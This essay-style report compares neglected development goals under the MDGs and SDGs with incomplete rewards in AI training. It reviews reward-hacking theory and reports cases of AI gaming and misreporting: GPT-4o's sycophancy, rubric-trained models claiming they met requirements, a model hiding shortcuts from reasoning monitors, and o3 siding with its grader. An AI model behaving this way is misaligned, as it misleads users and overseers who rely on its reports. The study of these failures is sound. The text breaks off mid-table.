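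Results have been mixed on the subjects that the MDGs left out. One of the best is on child marriage, which the SDGs do target and which has declined twice as fast over the past decade as in the decade before. The share of people with some form of social protection, such as a pension or child benefit, rose from 42.8 per cent in 2015 to 52.4 per cent in 2023. But learning has not improved in most of the places with comparable tests. Down To Earth's *UN SDG Report 2025 shows progress towards 35% targets stalled or reversing* (2025), which summarises the UN's 2025 figures by goal, lists inequality and decent work among the five goals where at least half of the targets with data had stalled or got worse. The MDGs had covered the other three, which were hunger, education, and water and sanitation.

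Being on the list therefore did not guarantee progress, even for targets carried over from the MDGs. The death rate for children under five fell by 13 per cent between 2015 and 2024, or about 1.5 per cent a year, compared with 3.9 per cent a year under the MDGs. The maternal mortality ratio fell from 228 to 197 between 2015 and 2023, or about 1.8 per cent a year, compared with around 3 per cent a year previously. To reach the target of 70 by 2030, it would now have to fall by 14.8 per cent a year.

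The decline in stillbirths has also slowed by about half, although stillbirths were on neither list and so had no target to dilute. This suggests that something other than the extra targets held back progress on all three measures. The comparison isn't clean, because the UN partly bases its stillbirth estimates on newborn deaths, and because the same midwives and clinics prevent both, so a longer list that weakened maternity care would have slowed progress on stillbirths too.

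There are many other causes. The pandemic interrupted nearly everything. Extreme poverty fell from nearly 14 per cent of the world's people in 2015 to about 11 per cent in 2019, jumped in 2020, and has fallen more slowly since 2022 than it did before the pandemic. It is expected to be 10 per cent in 2026, so most of the gain came in the first four years. Low- and middle-income countries owed foreign lenders a record $8.9 trillion in 2024, and servicing those debts cost more than ever before. Violent conflict is at its highest level in decades. Aid fell by 6.1 per cent in 2024, and the cut in 2025 was the largest on record in a single year.

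Most of these shocks fell outside the years from 2015 to 2019, when the UN says progress was already lagging. But four years is a short time to change a school system, and many of the indicators had no data yet. The MDGs, by contrast, benefited from rising aid and, until 2008, strong growth in poor countries. The difference in results may therefore reflect the conditions in each period rather than the increase from eight goals to 17.

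Xinhua's *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026) quotes the UN's deputy chief, Amina Mohammed, who says the goals "do deliver" where governments back them with political will and resources. The same is true of most things governments fund, with or without a goal. The goals deserve credit only if they produce some of that will or those resources, and research up to 2021 found little sign that they did.

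The clearest benefit of the longer list is that governments and agencies now measure many things they did not measure in 2015. This has reduced one kind of neglect and given campaigners data to use, but there is not much evidence that it led to more funding. The claim that the longer list weakened the influence of every target is plausible but unproven. The best evidence for it is the fall in the share of aid that goes to basic services, which also has other explanations.

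### What follows 2030

Formal talks on a successor to the Sustainable Development Goals have not begun. Koehler (2026), in *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030*, expects them to open at the UN General Assembly in autumn 2027. She notes that governments are already discussing a successor in the EU, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies.

The mood around the goals is much worse than in 2012. CIVICUS, a global alliance of campaign groups, reports in *SDGs* (2026) that governments at the UN's yearly review of the goals clashed over references to the climate crisis, gender and human rights that would once have passed without comment. It also says that powerful states want a less ambitious agenda next time, and that campaigners are shut out of the reviews. Most governments still support the SDGs, but SDSN describes the United States as actively opposed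 to them.

Opposition of this kind affects what a new list could contain. Reproductive health dropped out of the goals in 2000 because a few governments objected to it, and gender and human rights are again among the subjects in dispute. A government that wants to remove one of these subjects can ask for a shorter list without saying why, since many people want a shorter list for good reasons.

Proposals so far differ on whether to write new goals at all. In *No Need for New Goals*, Elsässer and Oo (2026) propose keeping the SDGs beyond 2030 and strengthening the institutions responsible for delivering them. This would avoid renegotiating the 2015 agreement at a bad time, but it would also preserve 169 targets that governments have mostly felt free to ignore. In *Beyond 2030*, Mbengue (2026) wants the next framework to combine more political realism with stronger accountability for human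 rights.

The IAEG-SDGs want to simplify the list without starting again. They suggest a small core of indicators for every country, supplemented by more detailed lists for particular subjects and regions, and they want statisticians to take part when governments choose the targets. This could restore some of the focus of the MDGs while keeping what the SDGs added. Much depends on how negotiators pick the core. If they choose indicators by the quality of the existing data, health, water and energy will easily be included, while justice and much of gender equality will be left to the secondary lists.

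## 2018 to 2026: What the record and the theory predict for AI systems

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, and picks up knowledge, habits and conventions from it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of tests for a computer program, a written rubric, or a reward model, which is a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers.

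The score is a proxy reward, because it stands in for what the developers want. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, separates several problems that people call "reward hacking". A model may exploit flaws in a learned grader, game the tests it can see, or tamper with the software that runs them. It may also, without malice, put too little effort into qualities that nobody measures. This last problem is the closest parallel to a government's neglect of secondary schools.

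Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), attributes such failures to objectives that compress what people want, unconstrained optimisation, and evaluation that stays the same while the model changes. The MDGs also compressed a broad agenda and hardly changed in 14 years.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued that every reward, like an ordinary contract, is incomplete. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce a term that nobody can verify. Designers of rewards face much the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regarded gaps in a reward as routine rather than as mistakes.

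They learned from Holmstrom and Milgrom that a designer may need to weaken the reward for behavior that is easy to measure. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers. A strong reward for arriving quickly could make the car less accommodating.

They also suggest rewarding an AI system for the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs for a social network might gain reward when the network grows and lose it when the press reports something offensive. A racist tag would then count against the system even if nobody had thought to list that mistake. But one tag rarely affects the size of a network, so it would be hard to tell from the reward which tags were good.

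Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on the implied terms that come from outside a written contract. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because courts, employers and the worker all treat "don't break things" as an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

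A fixed rule about vases would not solve this, since the boxes might hold medical supplies for an emergency. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems that could work out what the people around them would condemn in a given situation. In 2018 this was a distant research goal. Language models have since learned from many examples of people praising and condemning one another, so they may already be able to fill some of the gaps in their stated objectives.

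### How well language models fill gaps

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested this ability on real contracts. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict what it said. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models' accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. Arbel and Hoffman attribute around two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how deals work, and the rest to the wording of the particular contract.

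Models do much worse with rules that they could not have learned in pretraining. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model among other models that followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. The others refused to share their reasoning with a newcomer that broke the rule, without explaining why. Newcomers with only a memory of past rounds largely failed to learn the rule. Those with added components for inferring rules did better, but they also copied habits that did not affect acceptance, even when the researchers penalised the copying. Most unstated qualities that developers care about are more familiar than these rules, so the result matters mainly for the customs of a particular workplace or community.

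A model may also know an implied term and still not honour it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language model agents broke their contracts when it was convenient. Models also differ in how they fill gaps. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that different models interpreted the same written rules differently, so two developers could train with identical rules and get different behaviour.

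Pretraining therefore gives a model something like the worker's common sense about vases. The mathematical models of neglect differ mainly in whether they include this kind of common sense.

### When an incomplete reward does unlimited harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about L features of the world and an agent whose reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person's true value, U, rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so raising one feature eventually means lowering another. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The agent keeps changing the world to raise its reward as far as possible, without regard for the omitted features.

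Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the levels of these four, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure.

Suppose the site starts with levels of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a true value of 16. As the agent shifts resources to the rewarded features, revenue and engagement, true value rises at first and peaks at 20 when all four levels are 5. The agent continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. True value is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

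Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every feature missing from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded feature, and score higher. They note that this outcome may not be bad, since the minimum could be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is as bad as one likes. Choose any level of true value u, however low. If two conditions hold, an agent that pushes its reward to the limit will end up with true value no higher than u:

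- The states of the world that are both feasible and worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one feature missing from the reward has a low enough floor.

The set of states worth at least u is closed and bounded, so at least one state in it has the highest reward in the set. If a feature missing from the reward is above its floor in that state, the agent can lower it a little and raise a rewarded feature. This gives a higher reward than any state in the set, so the states with the highest rewards all lie outside the set and are worth less than u. An agent that keeps raising its reward must eventually leave the set. The argument doesn't depend on which features the reward includes or how the agent searches.

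Conversely, if the set is not closed and bounded for some u, an agent could pursue at least one incomplete reward to the limit without this guaranteed harm. To illustrate both conditions, suppose there are two features, x and y, whose sum can be at most 10, and the reward includes only x. If people will always accept one unit of x for one unit of y, true value is x + y, and neglecting y does no harm. If instead each unit lost from a feature doubles the damage, true value could be −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ.

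| Floor of y | Final x | Final y | True value if x and y are interchangeable | True value if damage doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 5 | 5 | 10 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| −5 | 15 | −5 | 10 | −32 |
| −10 | 20 | −10 | 10 | −1,024 |

Unlimited harm therefore requires a feature that can get worse without limit. The harm was limited in the first section's worked example because effort on the omitted item could not fall below zero, and it is limited in the website example because true value can't fall below 14.1. An assistant that stops explaining its answers has also reached a floor. But an assistant with access to bank accounts or medical records can do active harm, which is more like the bottom row of the table.

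Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem excludes some of the spillovers that mattered in the development record because it assumes that lowering any feature frees resources for others. An agent would have a reason to preserve an unlisted feature if lowering it made a listed one harder to raise, as closing maternity clinics would make newborn deaths harder to prevent. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) similarly compares the links among a model's output qualities with the links among tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

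### How hard the training pushes

The website example suggests that stopping early can avoid the harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of this, called "Goldilocks' law". However little information an objective can contain about what people want, there is some objective that, with a limited amount of optimisation, does better than an agent acting without any information. The paper does not show how a developer could find the right amount of optimisation.

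Without such a limit, they argue, a very capable agent needs an impractically detailed objective. Under their assumptions, a safe objective must contain at least d/p bits of information about people's preferences. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and d grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

This requirement can be small. In the simplest version of their model, if one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designers want a safe one at least half the time, d is about 4. If p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, far less than the data used to train a modern model. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although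 they consider a limited form of generalisation separately.

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained version, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues describe both as ways to limit optimisation. Either would also protect unlisted qualities that the pretrained model already had.

### Effective weights

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, do allow for values that the model has absorbed. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. More effort on a quality always improves it, but by less and less. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality the following weight:

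evaluated quality: λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ

unevaluated quality: (1 − λ)·wᵢ

Here wᵢ is how much the designers value quality i, and rᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards it. λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than values the agent has absorbed, drives behaviour. If two qualities are equally valuable, the evaluation covers only one of them, at its proper weight, and λ is ½, then the covered quality has a weight of 1 and the other ½. With square-root returns, the agent splits ten units of effort into 8 and 2, as in the first section's half-weight example.

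Unevaluated qualities get too little effort, which can be proved by contradiction. The ratio of a quality's weight to its true value is 1 − λ if the quality is unevaluated, and higher if it is evaluated, because the reward adds to its weight. Suppose an unevaluated quality got at least as much effort as it should. The agent equalises the gain from one more unit of effort across all qualities, so the others would also get at least as much as they should, and the evaluated ones would get more. Total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

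This proof soundly shows that the agent neglects the quality relative to an ideal split of effort. It does not show that the quality gets worse during training, or that the agent would have done better without the evaluation.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang define a quality's distortion index as the ratio of its effective weight to its true value. They claim that an evaluated quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. They propose calculating the index before a model's release to predict which qualities will suffer.

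That threshold is wrong because the qualities share one budget, so how much a quality gets depends on how its index compares with the others. In the example above, the evaluated quality has an index of 1, yet it gets 8 units instead of 5. If the evaluation rewarded it at only 0.8 of its value, its index would be 0.9, and it would still get about 7.6 units.

Calculating the index also requires knowing how much people value each quality, which is the information that an incomplete reward lacks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, uses a simpler version. The developer lists qualities and the tests that cover each one, and the software flags those with the weakest coverage. This could catch a quality that everyone agreed on but nobody tested, though not one that the developer forgot to list.

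### Whether tools shrink coverage

Many AI systems now use tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. Wang and Huang argue that tools make neglect worse because each pair of tools can go wrong in new ways. With T tools, they assume at least T + α·T(T − 1)/2 qualities, where α is the share of pairs that interact in ways that matter. If every pair does, ten tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers two qualities per tool would then cover 36 per cent of the qualities with ten tools and 4 per cent with 100. As the number of tools grows, the share covered tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number.

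The arithmetic is right, but it gives every quality equal weight. Most pairs of tools may raise only trivial issues, so an evaluation that covers a small share of the qualities could still cover most of what matters.

Wang and Huang consider the objection that one grader could judge the whole result. They reply that a single score covers only one quality, however complex the grader, because it gives the agent only one number. This confuses the number of outputs with the number of qualities that affect them. In their proof, K counts the qualities that the reward responds to. If a single score weighted every quality correctly, rᵢ would equal wᵢ for each one, so the agent's weights would equal the true ones and there would be no distortion. One number can rank answers correctly even though it cannot explain what was wrong with them. Real graders miss things because they lack information or weigh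 it badly, and reporting more scores would not by itself fix that.

Wang and Huang also claim that their first proof implies that distortion grows without limit as coverage shrinks, but the proof shows only that some distortion exists. The table gives the loss of true worth when all qualities are equally valuable, returns follow a square root and λ is ½.

| Share of qualities evaluated | Loss if the reward per evaluated quality stays the same | Loss if the same total reward falls on fewer qualities |
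|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 4 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 80 per cent |

If the reward for each evaluated quality stays the same, the loss almost disappears at low coverage, because the model's absorbed values then determine nearly everything it does. If the same total reward is instead divided among fewer and fewer qualities, the loss becomes severe. Wang and Huang describe λ as the degree to which evaluation drives behaviour, which fits the severe case better. Their proof leaves out how the reward changes as the number of tools grows, so their claim about tools is plausible but unproved.

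They also conjecture that, beyond some level of ability, an agent would start to spend effort making its work harder to evaluate, which would be a form of faking rather than neglect. They say they have not proved the conjecture.

### Whether a model has an effort budget

If effort were unlimited, an agent could improve listed and unlisted qualities together. The limits on a model's effort are less obvious than the limits on a government's money and staff.

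Wang and Huang point out that a model can do only a finite amount of computation when it answers. This matters if developers cap or penalise long answers, because a warning about a medicine's side effects then takes space from content that earns reward. It matters less when the model can write more. Some qualities, such as politeness, also take almost no extra computation.

Training adds other limits, because developers run only so many steps and a network can hold only so many skills. Some qualities conflict whatever the budget, as when a model must either correct a user's mistaken belief or flatter the user by agreeing. Training can also accidentally improve or worsen an unrewarded quality, because it adjusts parameters that many behaviours share. Treating effort as a fixed budget does not account for these changes.

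Wang and Huang need only assume that a model acts as if it divided a budget. They suggest testing this by varying the budget and how much of it each quality requires, then checking whether the model's choices are consistent with pursuing a single objective, but they leave the experiment for future work. Until someone runs it, the budget is best regarded as a reasonable description of tasks with tight limits and a doubtful one of other tasks.

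### Where the comparison with governments breaks down

Ministers who neglected secondary schools still faced pressure from parents, teachers and newspapers. During reinforcement learning there may be no such pressure, so a quality can decline without anyone objecting until customers use the finished model. Bisbee and colleagues found that growth in primary enrolment sped up most under governments that published little information, but this is only a weak hint from the development record that such pressure matters.

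*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) points out that human agents bring interests of their own, whereas designers choose an AI system's objective. This difference should help developers, but it only partly holds for a language model, which comes out of pretraining with habits that nobody chose individually. Those habits may protect qualities that the designers forgot, or introduce others that they would not want.

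LaCroix also stresses that an AI system has several principals, including developers, users and people whom its decisions affect. An omission that looks harmless to the developers who wrote the reward may therefore matter a great deal to someone who had no say in it. The omission of reproductive health from the MDGs was of this kind.

The MDG record offers little reassurance about AI training, mainly because training creates a stronger incentive. The MDGs changed some national plans but did not clearly change budgets, whereas a training run adjusts a model directly and repeatedly in whatever direction raises the score. There may have been no clear displacement after 2001 only because the MDGs' incentive was weak.

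Unlike the UN, developers can repeat the experiment. They can copy a pretrained model, train the copies with different rewards and give them the same tests. Relative neglect was nearly impossible to establish for governments, but it should be fairly easy to measure in a model once someone has thought of which quality to test.

### Five predictions

For an AI model, displacement means that an unlisted quality is worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Relative neglect means that the quality is worse than in a copy trained for the same length of time without the reward in question, for instance on good human examples.

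1. **Relative neglect appears before displacement.** Training makes models more capable overall, which can raise unlisted qualities even as they fall behind, much as aid for most sectors grew after 2001 while some lost share. It would count against this if unlisted qualities usually fell below their starting level early on, while the model was still improving quickly, or if they kept pace with the comparison copy.

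2. **Qualities that help listed ones survive.** If the reward is for passing tests, a coding model should keep reading existing code carefully, because that helps it pass. It has no such reason to keep its code easy for people to read. Stillbirths during labour, which fell faster than those before labour, may be a parallel. The prediction fails if helpful and unhelpful qualities decline equally at the same cost in effort.

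3. **Neglect is worst where the list is the only feedback.** Human ratings of the whole answer, or a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, should protect qualities that the list omits. If researchers added such feedback and the omitted qualities did no better, the weight that Wang and Huang give to other influences would be misplaced. The added feedback would have to respond to those qualities for the test to be fair.

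4. **More optimisation first helps and then harms.** As in the website example, overall quality should rise while the reward corrects real weaknesses, and later fall as the model gives up too much for small gains in score. This should happen only where unlisted qualities can get much worse and compete with listed ones. Long training runs in which the score kept rising under those conditions, with no eventual fall in overall quality, would be evidence against it.

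5. **More tools mean more neglect of what nobody evaluates.** Wang and Huang propose giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring qualities outside the evaluation. Researchers would need to keep the tasks equally difficult, since a model might do worse with more tools simply because the work is harder. No decline under those conditions would count against the claim. This is the least secure of the five, because it depends on how the reward changes as tools multiply.

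## 2025 and 2026: What trained AI systems neglect

A finished model may be poor at an unlisted quality because reinforcement learning drew effort away from it, or because the model was already poor at it before that training. To distinguish these causes, a study must compare the model with an earlier version or a differently trained copy, and few studies do. Gaming a listed quality is a different fault from neglecting an unlisted one.

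### Code that passes its tests

Developers can automatically reward a coding model for passing tests, but automating a reward for clear documentation is much harder. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests with human review. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests those programmers had written, and its code passed all of them in 38 per cent of attempts.

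METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts. They judged that none could go into the project without substantial extra work.

| Share of attempts with each fault, per cent | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100 | 25 |
| Too few tests supplied with the code | 91 | 100 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89 | 75 |
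| Formatting or data-type problems | 73 | 75 |
| Code verbose, fragile or hard to read | 64 | 50 |

Even the attempts that passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of a person's time to fix, about a third of the time the whole task originally took.

Cheating does not explain this gap, because the agent could not tailor its code to hidden tests, and METR excluded the attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online. But the gap does not show that training made documentation worse, because METR did not test the model before reinforcement learning, when its documentation might have been even worse. Similarly, the gap between primary and secondary enrolment could widen without any harm to secondary schools.

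The table also shows no sign that the agent traded documentation for working code within a task. If it had, the attempts that passed should have had worse documentation than those that failed. Four attempts are too few to settle this, and the agent may have been better able to do everything well on easier tasks.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reported a larger study. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that scores a model's solutions by running tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 solutions by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the solutions had passed the tests.

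The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore scaled the models' approval rates to that figure, so a model with 34 per cent approval would score 50. On this scale, the maintainers' approval averaged 24 points below the benchmark score. They would have rejected roughly half of the models' solutions that passed the tests.

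Of those rejections, the ones for verbose code or for ignoring a project's conventions are relevant to neglect, because the tests omit those qualities. Others were for code that passed the tests but did not fix the problem, which is a listed goal that the tests measure poorly. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the real gap may be larger.

Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. Relative neglect would produce such a gap, but the evidence is weak. The gap drops to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that led the field when they came out. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Anthropic may have trained for that directly, so it can't be counted as a side benefit of passing tests.

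METR does not think the gap reflects a limit on the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. If so, the models were able to write acceptable code but did not do so by default, which is closer to neglect than to inability. Nobody tested the effect of better instructions, however, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. Neither study gave the same model different numbers of tools, so the prediction that tools increase neglect is still untested.

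Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a model that has stopped cheating can still leave its code undocumented.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

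OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which measure such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

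A small example shows how that could happen without anyone making the main signal worse. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer one point more than a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings give the flattering answer two points more. If thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the frank answer scores 0.7 points higher overall. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. The preferred answer changes once thumbs ratings exceed a third of the weight, so a seemingly minor adjustment can reverse the model's behaviour.

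OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness generally looked good.
- A trial with a small number of users measured thumbs, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. They seemed to like it.
- Safety tests looked mainly for harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
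- Staff with long experience of the models talked to the new version, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Similarly, the MDGs included good governance in a target but gave it no indicator. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it now calls wrong.

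The user trial could not have caught the problem, because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery during training, they will probably do so in the trial too.

The episode was partly gaming and partly neglect. User approval was on the list as a stand-in for usefulness, and flattery raises approval without making an answer more useful. Candour suffered because the new signal did not reward it. GPT-4o already had some tendency to flatter, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing it for a while. But restoring the previous version brought back more balanced behaviour, so the update clearly made matters worse, which makes this a case of displacement. The responsible change is less certain, because the update also altered how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

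Wang and Huang use sycophancy as an example of their theory. If raters cannot tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward will overvalue pleasing them. This fits GPT-4o's sycophancy well, but Wang and Huang wrote nearly a year afterwards, so they explained it rather than predicted it.

The episode counts against the prediction that human ratings of whole answers protect qualities the list omits, because here such ratings caused the problem. They can only protect what raters notice and reward, and someone who has just read a flattering reply may be happy with it. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

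OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also committed to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to give more weight to staff who try a model by hand. Listening to testers could help OpenAI catch faults that, unlike sycophancy, nobody has identified yet.

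### Training against a checklist

Many useful answers can't be checked automatically, so developers increasingly train models against a rubric, a written checklist for a particular question. For a question about a painkiller, the rubric might give 3 points for advising when to see a doctor, 2 for the correct dose and 1 for a warning about alcohol. A second language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The share of points earned becomes the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

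An answer that covers all three points earns 6 out of 6, even if it also contains a page of irrelevant advice and a false claim about vitamins, because nothing on the list lowers the score for those.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect on medical questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared a model's answers from before and after rubric training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. Their preference must therefore have switched from the trained model to the untrained one on at least 64 per cent of the questions when the rubric was removed.

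This is the clearest case of displacement in a language model so far, because it has the baseline that the coding studies lack. The paper's examples of qualities that can decline when a rubric omits them are factual precision, relevance and conciseness. The training run used a strong judge, so the result is not mainly due to the judge wrongly marking rubric items as met.

However, the judges were language models, not doctors, and their overall preferences may be a poor guide to what helps a patient. The comparison also covers only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether the omitted qualities first improved and then fell below their starting point, as predicted.

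Models also game the criteria that rubrics do include. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned credit by claiming that their answers were correct or met the requirements. When the researchers told a judge not to give credit for such claims alone, the scores fell. Although a stricter judge can fix this problem, it still cannot mark an answer down for something the rubric never mentions.

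The same paper shows how a rubric can stop guiding training. The model learns from comparisons between eight answers to the same question. For one trained model, all eight got full marks on 41.2 per cent of questions, so the rubric could no longer be used to tell good answers from bad ones. On those questions, any further training signal has to come from other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for length.

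Including a quality in the rubric does not fully protect it either. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubrics into aspects of quality and tracked each one through training. As the total score rose, the scores for some aspects systematically fell. Adding scores together lets a model make up for a loss on a difficult criterion with a gain on an easy one. Similarly, water's share of aid fell under the MDGs even though water had a target.

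Xia and colleagues also tried to use a general preference between whole answers to recover qualities that the rubric had missed. Models trained this way generally gave better answers in chat, science and medicine than models trained on a single reward. This supports the prediction that broader feedback protects omitted qualities, at least when the feedback reflects them, which the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o apparently did not.

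Evidence also supports the prediction that more optimisation first helps and then harms. Earlier research found that when a model trains against a learned reward, its quality by a more reliable measure rises and then falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained with rubrics when it tested them on kinds of questions outside their training. *RubricArmor* (2026), which reviews this research, suggests that many of the faults are in the rubrics themselves and that existing remedies applied during training do not correct them.

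### Pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with another model's help, to catch misconduct. This works only while the reasoning reveals what the model intends to do. In March 2025 OpenAI warned that if developers strongly supervise the reasoning, a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

Google later measured such an effect. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not used to train any production model.

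Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, the number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary, which fell by 61 per cent, would have thought the problem was more than half solved. That fall is much larger than the fall in mentioned shortcuts because it counts words, and a model can mention a shortcut in fewer words.

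In a comparable run, Google removed this pressure by hiding the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. The model was already taking shortcuts before the pressure had any effect.

This was mainly gaming. Under pressure, the model stopped using many of the words that usually accompany bad behaviour while continuing the behaviour itself. But the developers also lost a truthful record of what the model was doing, which they valued but had not rewarded.

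OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well the reasoning could reveal misconduct, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less revealing, so its results may differ from Google's mostly because the amount of training pressure differed.

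### Siding with the grader

A model that wants to do what its developers intend behaves identically to one that wants to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a saved version of a model. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Then they gave both copies the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

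They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Share of attempts that broke the promise, per cent | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
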